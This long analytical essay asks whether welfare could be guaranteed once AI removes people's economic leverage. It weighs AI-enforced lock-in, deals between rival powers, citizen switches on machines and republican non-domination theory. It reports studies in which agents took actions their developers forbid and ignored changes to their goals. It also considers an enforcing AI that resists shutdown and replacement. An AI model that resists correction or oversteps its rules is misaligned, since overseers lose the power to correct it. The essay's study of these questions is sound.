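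### How small a threat would be enough

Acemoglu and Robinson's result assumes that both sides respond only to present conditions, but real people might remember a broken promise and revolt at the next opportunity. Suppose that the elite has an income of Y a year, has promised T every year, and faces danger in one year out of five. If it breaks the promise in a safe year, it keeps Y a year until the next dangerous year, when it loses everything. That income is worth about 3.6Y on average. If it keeps the promise, it has Y − T every year, worth 10(Y − T). The elite therefore does better by keeping the promise as long as T is less than about 64% of its income.

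This result is more hopeful, especially if comfort is cheap. If comfort takes 2% of the elite's income, a threat of revolt in one year out of about 440 would be enough to make providing it worthwhile. If comfort takes 0.02%, a threat in one year out of about 45,000 would be enough. An elite that could lose everything should not take even a small risk to save so little. People might therefore need little leverage to enforce a promise of cheap comfort, and the pessimistic argument fully applies only when their leverage is almost gone. If the chance of a threat is exactly zero, the elite does better by breaking any promise that costs it something, however well people remember broken promises.

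In this calculation the elite can deal with the threat only by paying for people's comfort. It could also spend money on reducing the threat, and would do so if surveillance and robot police cost less than comfort. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda for studying how AI systems behave and how people behave around them, describes a model that includes this choice, with redistribution, regulation of automation and repression as alternatives. In the model, automation and repression each make the other more worthwhile, because an elite that can suppress dismissed workers has less reason to limit automation, and automation creates more unrest to suppress. Cheap machine policing could therefore remove even the small threat that would have led the elite to provide for people.

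### Voters, taxes and robot soldiers

Paul Christiano, who thinks AI rulers might well be slightly kind, disputed the idea that people would depend on anyone's benevolence. Replying to *The benevolence of the butcher*, he accepted that human labour will have no real economic value in the long run, but proposed that states own or tax capital and spend the proceeds on their citizens. Companies pay tax because states collect it under threat of force, and he argued that citizens don't depend on the state's kindness while they can vote.

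Christiano added that the owners of AI are in much the same position as voters, because almost everything a rich person has is a legal title that courts and police are expected to uphold. Machines that reliably do what their designers intended might make formal authority more secure, but he saw no reason why this would help shareholders more than a government with legal authority over the army and the power to tax. He argued that a democracy in which labour was worthless would still have fewer plausible challengers than a monarchy and a better way to decide who rules next. He also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour earns 60% of national income.

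The blogger answered that institutions might outlive mutual need for a while, out of inertia, until people in power gradually realised what they could get away with. Feudal lords obeyed a king because he kept the balance between them, and most kings lost their power when firearms and industry made that arrangement obsolete. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who wants to overthrow a government with a private army today has to recruit many people in secret, and one of them may talk, whereas an AI army would not inform on its owner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei raises the same worry about governments, since a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

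Formal power needs someone willing to enforce it, and with an automated army, enforcing an election result would depend on whose orders the machines follow. A president who had sole command of them could ignore the result. But the vote could be safer than it is now if the machines also followed a court's order to stand down, because they can't be bribed or frightened into ignoring the court.

Christiano largely accepts this. He says societies will have to turn the informal checks people now provide into formal ones, and that an army will find it harder to verify AI products than physical weapons. Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, and that governments should not use such weapons on their own people. The LessWrong post goes further, dismissing shares in a national AI fund as pieces of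 paper and suggesting that every citizen get part of a cryptographic key that the AI would require before accepting any order. The blogger admits to not knowing how to do this without letting a single person freeze the country.

All three therefore agree that much depends on who controls the machines that enforce the rules. If voters do, they still have leverage and may not need a guarantee. Christiano gives good reasons to think a democracy could keep that control, but he does not say what people could rely on if it did not.

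### Withdrawal, or only the lack of a guarantee

People with no leverage depend on how much their rulers value their comfort (v), but rulers would withdraw that comfort only if v were less than the cost of providing it (c). Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show that v would be less than c, because it assumes an elite that cares only about its own income. That is a reasonable simplification in a theory of why elites gave up power, but it leaves open whether an elite with a slight concern for others would refuse to pay a trivial cost.

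Competition is a better reason to expect rulers to withdraw provision, but its pressure should ease as they grow richer, and rivals might agree on limits. Carvalho's isolated elites would be a danger even without competition, though he presents them as a possible catastrophe, not a forecast. Oil states with similar revenues also treat their citizens very differently, which is hard to explain if provision depends only on whether rulers need people.

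Some writers who expect human labour to lose its value think that strong enough AI would make material comfort fairly safe, at least while humans stay in control and political resistance to despotism continues. They fear instead a society in which inherited capital determines everyone's place and nobody can rise through talent or work. They can still agree with Kulveit and colleagues about incentives, since a population can lose its influence long before it loses its income.

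People may also use their leverage before they lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Dorrell describes resistance that has already begun. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 won protection against fully automated equipment, but not a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. Hollywood writers won limits on AI scripts after striking for nearly five months. These gains could slow the loss of leverage, though workers would find it hard to defend them once employers no longer needed their labour.

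The view is therefore much stronger as an argument against a guarantee than as a prediction of misery. It gives good reason to doubt any promise that depends on a need AI will remove, including a tax that a future government could repeal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone a share of AI's profits. The LessWrong post jokes that this might work if Altman became the world's only capitalist, became immortal so that nobody inherited his position, and bound himself never to abandon his values.

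## The view that AI systems can make a welfare promise irrevocable

Some writers think AI could take away rulers' freedom to end welfare provision. Those who expect provision to end assume that rulers will keep this freedom. Human officials who swear to uphold a welfare law grow old, take bribes and give in to threats. An AI system trained to uphold the same law might do none of these things, and might still refuse orders to stop the payments long after everyone who signed the law has died.

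In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out how such a system could last. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. The philosopher William MacAskill condensed their argument into four steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works are about whether a ruler could fix almost any set of values for millions of years, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion or a whole constitution. Neither is about welfare, but a promise of comfort could be fixed in the same way.

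Both call this lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locking in at a particular time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and has far fewer likely outcomes afterwards.

### From a written promise to an enforced one

Rulers would begin by writing the guarantee down, but a text is a poor record of what its writers meant. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought of technologies they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore preserve the rulers' intentions in a mind that can be consulted. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the rulers until it could predict how they would judge a new one. If technology allowed, computer emulations of the rulers' brains could judge new cases instead.

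The system must then aim to keep the promise rather than to obey the ruler. Getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough here. The system would not need to be smarter than a person, and it could be slow and expensive, because a ruler who dominated the world could ban faster rivals. Its designers could test it in many simulated crises and, if they learned to interpret its internal workings, check directly for disloyal plans.

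The AI also needs the means to enforce the promise. MacAskill suggests that the AI could run the country, or that every police and military robot could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and defer to the AI when the text is unclear. To keep people comfortable, the AI would also need to control farms, clinics and power stations, or have the money to buy what they produce.

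In the provision condition, the enforcing AI retaliates in place of the people. Suppose that comfort costs 20 a year, the ruler doesn't value it and people cannot resist. If the AI is certain to detect a missed payment and seize 100 from the ruler, the expected loss, qL, is 100 and the ruler pays. If the ruler has a nine in ten chance of disabling the AI first, qL falls to 10, which is less than the cost of comfort, and the payments stop. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the AI is protected from the ruler who commissioned it.

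Keeping copies of its data protects the system against accidents. If it kept three copies, and each had a one in a thousand chance of damage at a given point, the majority would be wrong there only about three times in a million. Storing the copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, would also protect the data against earthquakes and fires.

Copying doesn't stop value drift, which means gradual change in what an AI system aims at. An AI that manages hospitals for a century has to learn about new diseases and new machines, and what it learns may alter its aims. The founders would have the institution reload the original system from storage to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The institution could also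 reset the everyday systems often, or have them supervised by systems that learn less and so are less likely to drift.

For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues propose waking many copies of the original, briefing each one differently and taking a majority vote. This removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy. They suggest that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from such an argument. In the extreme case, the institution would halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, to prevent questions from arising that the founders' values couldn't settle.

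Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to settle parts of space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that even one AI guard for every person would be affordable. At 2022 prices, renting computing power probably equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for constant surveillance, and they expect the price to fall a lot. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough. Even without the guards, an institution this strong would itself be an AI ruler, and people would depend on its aims instead of a human ruler's.

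A single country could do all this within its borders, and MacAskill adds that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them if each could inspect the other's systems. A reader of his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked what would happen if several such institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suspected that natural selection would determine the outcome. An institution that had to keep billions of people comfortable would spend resources on them that its rivals would not, so it would face the same danger as the generous ruler with a stingy neighbour.

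Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible but say little about whether it is likely. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less certain of those about alignment and drift because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an Earthbound civilisation that accepts stagnation could stay stable for millions of years.

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people alive today will fix much of the long-run future. One of his reasons is what he calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that can secure its power for 10 years can use that time to secure it for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure it for the next 40. He also points out that rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves. That is a good reason to expect rulers to lock in their own power, but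 they can want to keep power without wanting to bind themselves to share what they gain from it.

### What the text would have to settle

Suppose the founders promise everyone enough food, decent housing, medical care and physical safety. They could define comfort as a fixed list of goods, but lists go out of date. One drawn up in 1926 would have left out antibiotics. They could instead promise a fixed share of everything the economy produces. That share would keep pace with growth, but it might buy too little after a collapse or a sharp rise in the price of land, and a hostile ruler might move production to places the accounts left out.

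Alternatively, the text could let the reloaded original judge what counts as comfort, since it would know what the promise was for. But the original would have been inactive for a century, and whoever briefed it could influence its judgement by choosing what to tell it. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies the evidence in different orders and letting some copies advise on how to brief the others. They accept that this would reduce the arbitrariness but not eliminate it.

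Defining a person is harder. A century from now, "everyone" might have to cover people who have moved their minds into computers, or AI systems that may be conscious. If people in computers count, one of them could make a million copies of herself overnight, each with a claim to be kept safe and comfortable. If they don't count, a dying woman who chose to live on in a computer would lose her protection on moving there, and anyone could delete her.

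Population growth would be a problem even if everyone were an ordinary human. A population growing by 1% a year would be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. The text of the promise would have to limit births, let comfort per person shrink or commit the ruler to providing ever more. MacAskill's example shows how a mistake in the text could last. The constitution that Madison and Hamilton defended counted three-fifths of enslaved people when it allocated seats in Congress, and gave those people no rights. If the two men's ghosts had the final say on the constitution, that might still be the law.

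Some disputes would raise questions the founders had never discussed. A ruler might move people into tiny cells with virtual mansions and claim to have met the promise of decent housing. Parents might refuse a treatment that their child needs. A group might want to leave for another planet, where the institution could no longer keep them safe. When reloaded copies can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues would have the institution pick an option that is imperfect but certainly not catastrophic. That works well for a dispute about money, since payments can continue in the meantime, but for the sick child every option, including delay, favours one side.

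### Who may amend it

A guarantee that could contain so many mistakes needs some way to correct them, but anyone who can change its text can also end it.

| Who may amend | Mistakes that could be corrected | How the guarantee could end |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | Any that the ruler notices and minds | The ruler repeals it |
| A large majority of the people | Those that hurt many voters | Propaganda persuades voters to give it up, or they cut off a minority |
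| A court or panel | Those that someone brings before it | The ruler chooses, bribes or frightens its members |
| The enforcing AI | Those that it recognises as mistakes | Its aims drift and it reinterprets the promise |
| Nobody | None | Enforcement fails |

A compromise that allows only improvements to the promise would still give somebody the power to amend it, because somebody would have to judge what counts as an improvement. Better medicine paid for by smaller homes would help the sick but leave the healthy worse off. Admitting a million computer people would benefit them but perhaps leave everyone else worse off.

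How hard the guarantee should be to amend depends on how long it has to last. Suppose an amendment procedure carries a 0.5% chance each year that someone will use it to abolish the guarantee. The chance of losing the guarantee is then about 39% over a century and about 92% over five centuries. Suppose also that a text nobody can change has a 30% chance of containing a serious mistake. The two risks are similar over a century, but over five centuries the unchangeable text looks far safer. However, the mistake might permanently exclude a whole class of people, and few would accept a 30% chance of that.

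MacAskill leans towards flexibility. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. His practical example is Intelsat, a multilateral project to build the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and settled the permanent terms years later.

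An expiry clause suits partners who will still need one another when they renegotiate, but it would be nearly useless in a promise to people who are losing their leverage. After nineteen years, they might have nothing left to bargain with, and the ruler could let the guarantee lapse by doing nothing. The payments would instead have to continue by default, with only the definitions coming up for review.

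Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. If an AI carried out the results of votes whatever the ruler wanted, people would regain real leverage, which they could use to defend or amend the guarantee. This comes close to Christiano's answer to the LessWrong post, except that an AI enforces the result instead of officials who respect an election. But a ruler who controls the news might not need to defy the voters, because the ruler could influence how they vote.

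### Why a ruler would agree

Herd doubts that secure rulers would give up their freedom to change course, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution with a goal they couldn't later change. There are still some reasons why a ruler might make such a commitment.

A ruler who wants people's cooperation while they can still withhold it gains by making his promise unbreakable, because they would not trust an ordinary one. Finnveden and colleagues cautiously suggest that AI could solve commitment problems, since rivals could jointly design a system that embodied their compromise and give it the military power to enforce it. A ruler might also want to bind his successors or his future self because he distrusts them. If he is very rich, he gives up little by permanently committing a small part of the budget.

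A ruler wants its promises to be believed only while it wants something in return, so this motive fades as people lose leverage. A ruler could have a longer-lasting reason to make a binding promise if it distrusted its successors, but only if it already cared what became of the people. Rivals, however, can want guarantees from one another even if none of them cares about anyone else.

### Deals struck before anyone has won

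Fin Moorhouse built on this in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Moorhouse argues that some good deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. This is a reply to the common view that humanity should put off permanent decisions until it knows more.

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a lead so great that it could take almost everything. Each controls 10 units of resources now. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. Moorhouse assumes that each side cares equally about every tenfold increase, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). An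 even split would give each side 5,000, so both would accept it unless one was more than about 92% likely to win.

The same reasoning supports a much smaller promise, that the winner will look after the loser. If the winner kept 9,900 units and left the loser 100, the gamble would be worth about 995 to each side, roughly ten times its value without a deal. Giving up 1% of the prize would make such a large difference because it removes the worst outcome.

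These deals are between powers, though, and the general population has no chance of winning that it could trade. Suppose the two sides also agreed to spend 200 units on comfort for everyone else. The gamble would then be worth about 985 to each side instead of 995. Each would lose almost nothing, but neither would gain anything, so selfish rivals would have no reason to include everyone. They might do it if voters could still insist, or if many of the people negotiating feared that they or their families would end up outside the winning group. The winner would also find it harder to evade a promise to everyone than a promise to a list of named people.

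Individuals could not easily buy this protection for themselves. Moorhouse notes that common-law courts generally won't enforce a sale of income expected from a contract that doesn't yet exist, and a private claim on future AI wealth might amount to such a sale. He also doubts that people would judge these sales well. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums during hyperinflation. He would cap the share of future resources that anyone can stake, and let a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. However, that model could also cancel good deals.

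To hold a great power to a deal, each side might install AI systems that would damage its own country if it broke the terms. Or the two sides could jointly build an impartial military run by AI systems bound to those terms. But each side would have to verify what the other's systems would really do, and either might secretly prepare to break away. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal would hold, though he is more hopeful than not. A reader of his summary, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful, saying that history is full of stronger parties who dishonoured earlier deals.

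A welfare promise would be more secure if two rival rulers built the AI system that enforces it, because neither could switch it off alone. People would not have to rely on a ruler's willingness to be bound by his own machine. But they would need the two rulers to remain rivals, because if the rulers became friends they could dismantle the system together.

### Leaving people a lever

Another approach is to let people themselves keep the means to retaliate. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks proposals for sharing AI's profits by how much control they give people over the machines that generate those profits.

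A universal basic income gives citizens the least control, because they receive money from a state that may stop paying. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on their behalf. Under universal basic capital, people own shares directly. In the extreme version, each citizen owns actual equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct them, shut them down or destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely risky, but they think it shows how far tangible control could go. People could switch off machines as workers now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho discuss equipment in general, but computing hardware would be an obvious choice, since rulers who govern through AI would depend on it.

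A switch of this kind raises L in the provision condition. Suppose again that comfort costs 20 a year and that citizens' machines produce 100 a year that the ruler needs. If there is a one in four chance that enough people would switch them off together, qL is 25 and even an indifferent ruler would provide comfort. If the ruler could build replacements within three months, the loss would be only 25, qL would drop to about 6 and provision would end. The switch therefore gives citizens less leverage as the ruler's factories become faster.

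A ruler with robot police might also seize the machines or threaten their owners before the owners could act. Each owner who pulled the switch would lose income, so many would leave it to others. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might be able to install the switches more cheaply, or at least more quickly, than millions of small owners could, but a state that installs a switch may also learn how to disable it. The LessWrong proposal to give every citizen part of a cryptographic key has similar problems. Unlike an AI-enforced promise, though, it would not require anyone to define comfort for all time, because people could decide for themselves when the ruler had broken the promise.

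Trammell and Ho also give the case against worrying. Almost every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour the economy values little, and these payments need not stop. Taxpayers keep paying partly because the legal system would punish anyone who refused. In principle, the owners of robots could hold one another to a yearly gift to everyone else in the same way. But a shock, or new bargaining among the owners, could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

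### How well current AI systems hold an aim

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a fictional hedge fund. The models had standing instructions to maximise profit but faced pressure from news and messages to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, all the newer models stuck to profit almost perfectly, and only an older one, GPT-4o-mini, drifted.

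The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Several inherited the drift, and among those tested only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version of the test, some models understood the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought.

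This matters for the plan to reload an original system to check its successors, because the original would have to study what the successors had done. The experiment suggests giving the checker as little of the record as possible, though it doesn't show that the check would fail, since the models were continuing a task, not judging someone else's work.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would accept a new goal. After 15 rounds, they changed the standing instructions to the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one. When a user's message contradicted the standing instructions in another test, the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly failed to follow those instructions. It therefore ignored a legitimate change in one setting and accepted an improper one in another, and an AI enforcing a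 welfare promise would have to handle both correctly.

Developers' written rules are a closer parallel to a constitution. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to test whether models followed their makers' rules in adversarial situations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 broke its rules in 15.0% of cases, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.0%. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2). The paper could not establish from outside what caused the gains, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

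This is rapid progress, but even 2% is a high failure rate for a promise meant to last. If an enforcer faced one such situation a month and gave way 2% of the time, it would have only about a 9% chance of never giving way in ten years. With a majority vote among five copies, the chance would be about 99% over ten years and 91% over a century if the copies erred independently. Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

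Results are worse when models act as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), instructions to comply raised average legal compliance from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached 70%. The study also tested 16 models on actions that their own developers forbid. Claude Opus 4.8 took such actions in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine models did so in most runs. The spread suggests that whether a model keeps to a rule depends a good deal on how its developer trains it. That is encouraging for careful founders, but people who have to trust careless ones would be at risk.

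Outsiders also have trouble checking what an AI system is aiming for. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow their specifications. At present, people who gave up their leverage in return for an AI-enforced promise would largely have to trust the developer's account of the AI's goals.

### When the owner orders the payments to stop

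Developers try to build AI systems that accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but humans should always be able to shut it down. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, can also be revised, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls them a "living document".

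Documents like Claude's constitution are weak constraints on the companies that write them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and can rewrite it at any time. The company could even retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. A ruler who kept the same power over an AI that enforces a welfare promise could cancel the promise by retraining the AI.

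Developers have good reasons to keep this power. They can't yet verify a system's goals, so the ability to change it or shut it down is their main protection if training goes wrong. Menon and colleagues warn that agents resistant to drift may also resist correction.

To guarantee the payments, the system would have to refuse orders to stop them and also prevent its own shutdown and replacement, because the owner could otherwise switch it off and install one that obeyed. Resisting shutdown and replacement is among the behaviours that safety researchers fear most. If the system's aims were slightly wrong, or if it had misunderstood what the founders meant by "person", nobody could stop it.

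As a compromise, the system could accept correction only when several independent parties agree, such as the ruler, a court and a majority of citizens. *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a similar proposal for AI companies, with outside enforcers they can't dismiss and amendments they don't control. As a modest first step, it suggests an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a model's release by 90 days. It is doubtful, for a welfare promise as for a company, whether the members of such a body would stay independent of a ruler who controlled everything else.

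An irrevocable promise is also hard to time. It is prudent to keep AI systems correctable until people can reliably check their aims, and only then to make the promise irrevocable. By then, the rulers may no longer need anything from the people they made it to. Making it irrevocable earlier, while people can still insist on it, means entrusting everyone's food and safety to a system whose aims nobody can yet reliably check. The founders could arrange in advance for the system to stop accepting changes once it had passed certain tests, and Finnveden and colleagues do expect stability to grow in stages. But until it passed them, the rulers could still change the system, and could use that power to cancel the arrangement.

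## The view that comfort held at another's pleasure is never guaranteed

People could live well for centuries under rulers who kept the power to cancel their welfare arrangement but never used it. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the ancient Roman republic, would say that this comfort was never secure, because it always depended on what the rulers wanted.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended this idea since his book *Republicanism* (1997). His central example is a slave whose kind master gives no orders and lets him live as he pleases. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he lives this way only because the master allows it. Pettit explained in an interview with Persuasion that, for the Romans, simply having a master made a person unfree.

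Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. Interfering means removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or threatening to do any of these. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time, so the worker speaks only by permission. American colonists made a similar complaint about British taxes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if Parliament took only a penny from them, its power to do so without their consent meant it could take everything they had.

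In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a master's self-restraint does not end domination. Someone who sincerely believes that interfering is wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice, so the check has to come from outside. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and tells him to return it only 24 hours after being asked. The friend blocks the drinker's choice, but on the drinker's terms. If the friend decided for himself when to return the key, he would dominate the drinker, even if he acted out of concern for the drinker's health.

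*The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) extends this reasoning to personal relationships. Some goods exist only if they would survive a change of circumstances. For example, a friend's help is a mark of friendship only if the friend would also have helped when it was less convenient.

### The comfortable subject

If a ruler controls all the farms, clinics and power stations, ending provision would remove almost every option people have. That would arguably be interference, although declining to give someone money usually is not. The ruler could also attach conditions to provision, such as silence about how the ruler governs. Pettit counts access to material resources among the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to have secure in order to flourish. He wants welfare laws partly so that nobody can exploit another person's need.

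A guarantee of comfort has to hold even if the ruler stops wanting to provide it, which is much the same test Pettit sets for freedom. Comfort is not guaranteed merely because the ruler's wishes never change, just as a house is not insured merely because it never burns down. Pettit similarly says that people who learn that someone once had power over them will realise they were not fully free at the time, even if nothing happened.

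This argument does not depend on predicting that rulers will withdraw comfort, so it is compatible with Herd's optimism about their characters and with Alexander's arithmetic.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI systems that themselves rule. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that even pets with kind owners are still pets. He expects people would try to please the machines, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how the machines might react.

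### Whether a reliable ruler is good enough

The freedom theorists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer are among the critics who think Pettit gives too much weight to what powerful people could do and too little to what they are likely to do. As Simpson summarises the objection, an account of freedom that considers the probability of interference over time can explain everything valuable about non-domination, including the assurance it gives. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone. Kramer thinks the giant has dominating power but takes away nobody's freedom. By the same reasoning, people with a reliably kind ruler are nearly as secure as they would be if the ruler could not stop providing for them.

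Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans ignore probability. No protection is perfect, so republicans want non-interference to be as likely as possible in every situation, including one in which the powerful turn hostile. They would want this even if hostility were very unlikely.

Suppose one ruler has a 99.9% chance of wanting to provide comfort throughout a person's life but is free to stop. Another ruler doesn't care about people, but a rule he cannot change forces him to provide comfort. The mechanism that enforces the rule has a 2% chance of failing during the person's life.

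| Ruler | Chance that he stays willing | Chance of comfort if he is unwilling | Overall chance of comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind but free to stop | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Indifferent but bound by a rule | 0% | 98% | 98% |

Carter and Kramer's approach favours the kind ruler, whose people are 20 times less likely to lose their comfort. On Pettit's approach, people under the kind ruler have no protection in the one situation where they would need it, while people under the indifferent ruler have considerable protection. Only the rule is a guarantee, though an imperfect one. If the figures were correct, people who cared only about staying comfortable should still choose the kind ruler.

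The 99.9%, however, is somebody's judgement of what another person will want for decades, and it may be wrong. If there is a one in twenty chance that the true figure is 50%, the overall chance of comfort falls to about 97.4% (0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5), slightly below the 98% for the ruler bound by the rule. The 98% might be wrong as well, especially if AI systems enforce the rule and nobody can reliably check their aims. But engineers can at least test a mechanism by ordering it to stop, whereas nobody can make a ruler hostile to see what he would do.

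People would be even better off with a kind ruler who was also bound by the rule, because they would lose their comfort only if the ruler changed his mind and the mechanism failed. If these two events were independent, the chance of both would be one in 50,000, compared with one in 1,000 if people relied on his kindness alone. Both sides therefore have reason to recommend binding a kind ruler, provided the rule itself does no harm.

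The kind ruler's 99.9% could also hide differences between people. He might be almost certain to provide for those who flatter him but much less likely to provide for his critics. The critics would then fail Pettit's practical test of non-domination, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power. Carter and Kramer's approach can also account for the problem, but only if the critics' chances are estimated separately. Some republicans have moved closer to this approach. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde, 2024) describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference.

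### Whether any society could meet the standard

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, none strong enough to overpower him alone, though any two could together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is safe only because of their goodwill, so they dominate him. Simpson thinks the same is true if all three are benevolent, because only his masters' restraint protects the slave, and Pettit says that is not enough.

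Simpson gives a realistic parallel. Upper-caste villagers in India have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for drawing water from shared wells. If every villager sincerely gave up caste prejudice, a Dalit could draw water without fear, but only the villagers' convictions would stop them from attacking together.

The state can protect people from such attacks, but it might dominate them itself. Pettit relies on the people to prevent this by being ready to resist the government together. Simpson replies that people who can jointly resist a state can also jointly overpower any individual, so either the state or the people will dominate each citizen. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. If he is right, people could not enforce a guarantee of comfort that depended on nobody's goodwill. He allows that machines might one day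 protect people without intending to.

Lovett and Pettit accept that self-restraint does not remove domination, but deny that people are able to overpower someone just because they would succeed if they acted together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many pairs of neighbours would succeed if they attacked her. But two neighbours who wanted to do so would each have to know that the other wanted to, and they would have to agree when and where to meet. In a healthy society, it would be risky for either to raise the idea with the other. Until they overcame these obstacles, they would not yet dominate her, though they might come to.

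The situation is different for a Black man who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help force him out, so they dominate him even if nobody says anything.

Pettit argues that the people as a whole can check a government because elections, courts and protests give them ready-made plans for doing so. They have no such plan for attacking a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

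This reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily join forces, although on their account the masters do not yet dominate him. People who want to know whether their food supply is safe would care about that danger whether or not it counts as domination. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds republicans' protection requirement too vague to settle whether freedom as they define it is possible. A guarantee of comfort would need to specify more precisely whose changes of mind it must survive, and which ones.

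Simpson's objection excuses AI rulers less than it might seem to. A single ruler whose machines obey him needs no accomplices, so the obstacles that protect the jogger would not protect his subjects. Those obstacles would also not help much against a few executives who meet every week, know one another's wishes and have a procedure for acting together, like the customers in the café. Even if all security depends on someone's restraint, it matters how many people would have to abandon theirs. Suppose that each of five officials has a 10% chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop provision, people have about a 41% chance of losing it. If all five have to agree, the chance is one in 100,000. Real officials influence one another, so the chance of all five agreeing would be higher, but people would still be far safer if stopping provision needed everyone's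 agreement.

### Whether domination is the right complaint

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the wrong in slavery and caste is better described as subordination, which means ranking below another person. In his view, greater power alone does not subordinate anyone. The powerful person must also use or welcome that power, or the weaker person must submit to it. Pettit illustrates the difference with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Nora's problem is her inferior rank, Torvald could solve it by having complete goodwill toward her and regretting his power, but if her problem is the power itself, only a change in the law or customs that support it will help.

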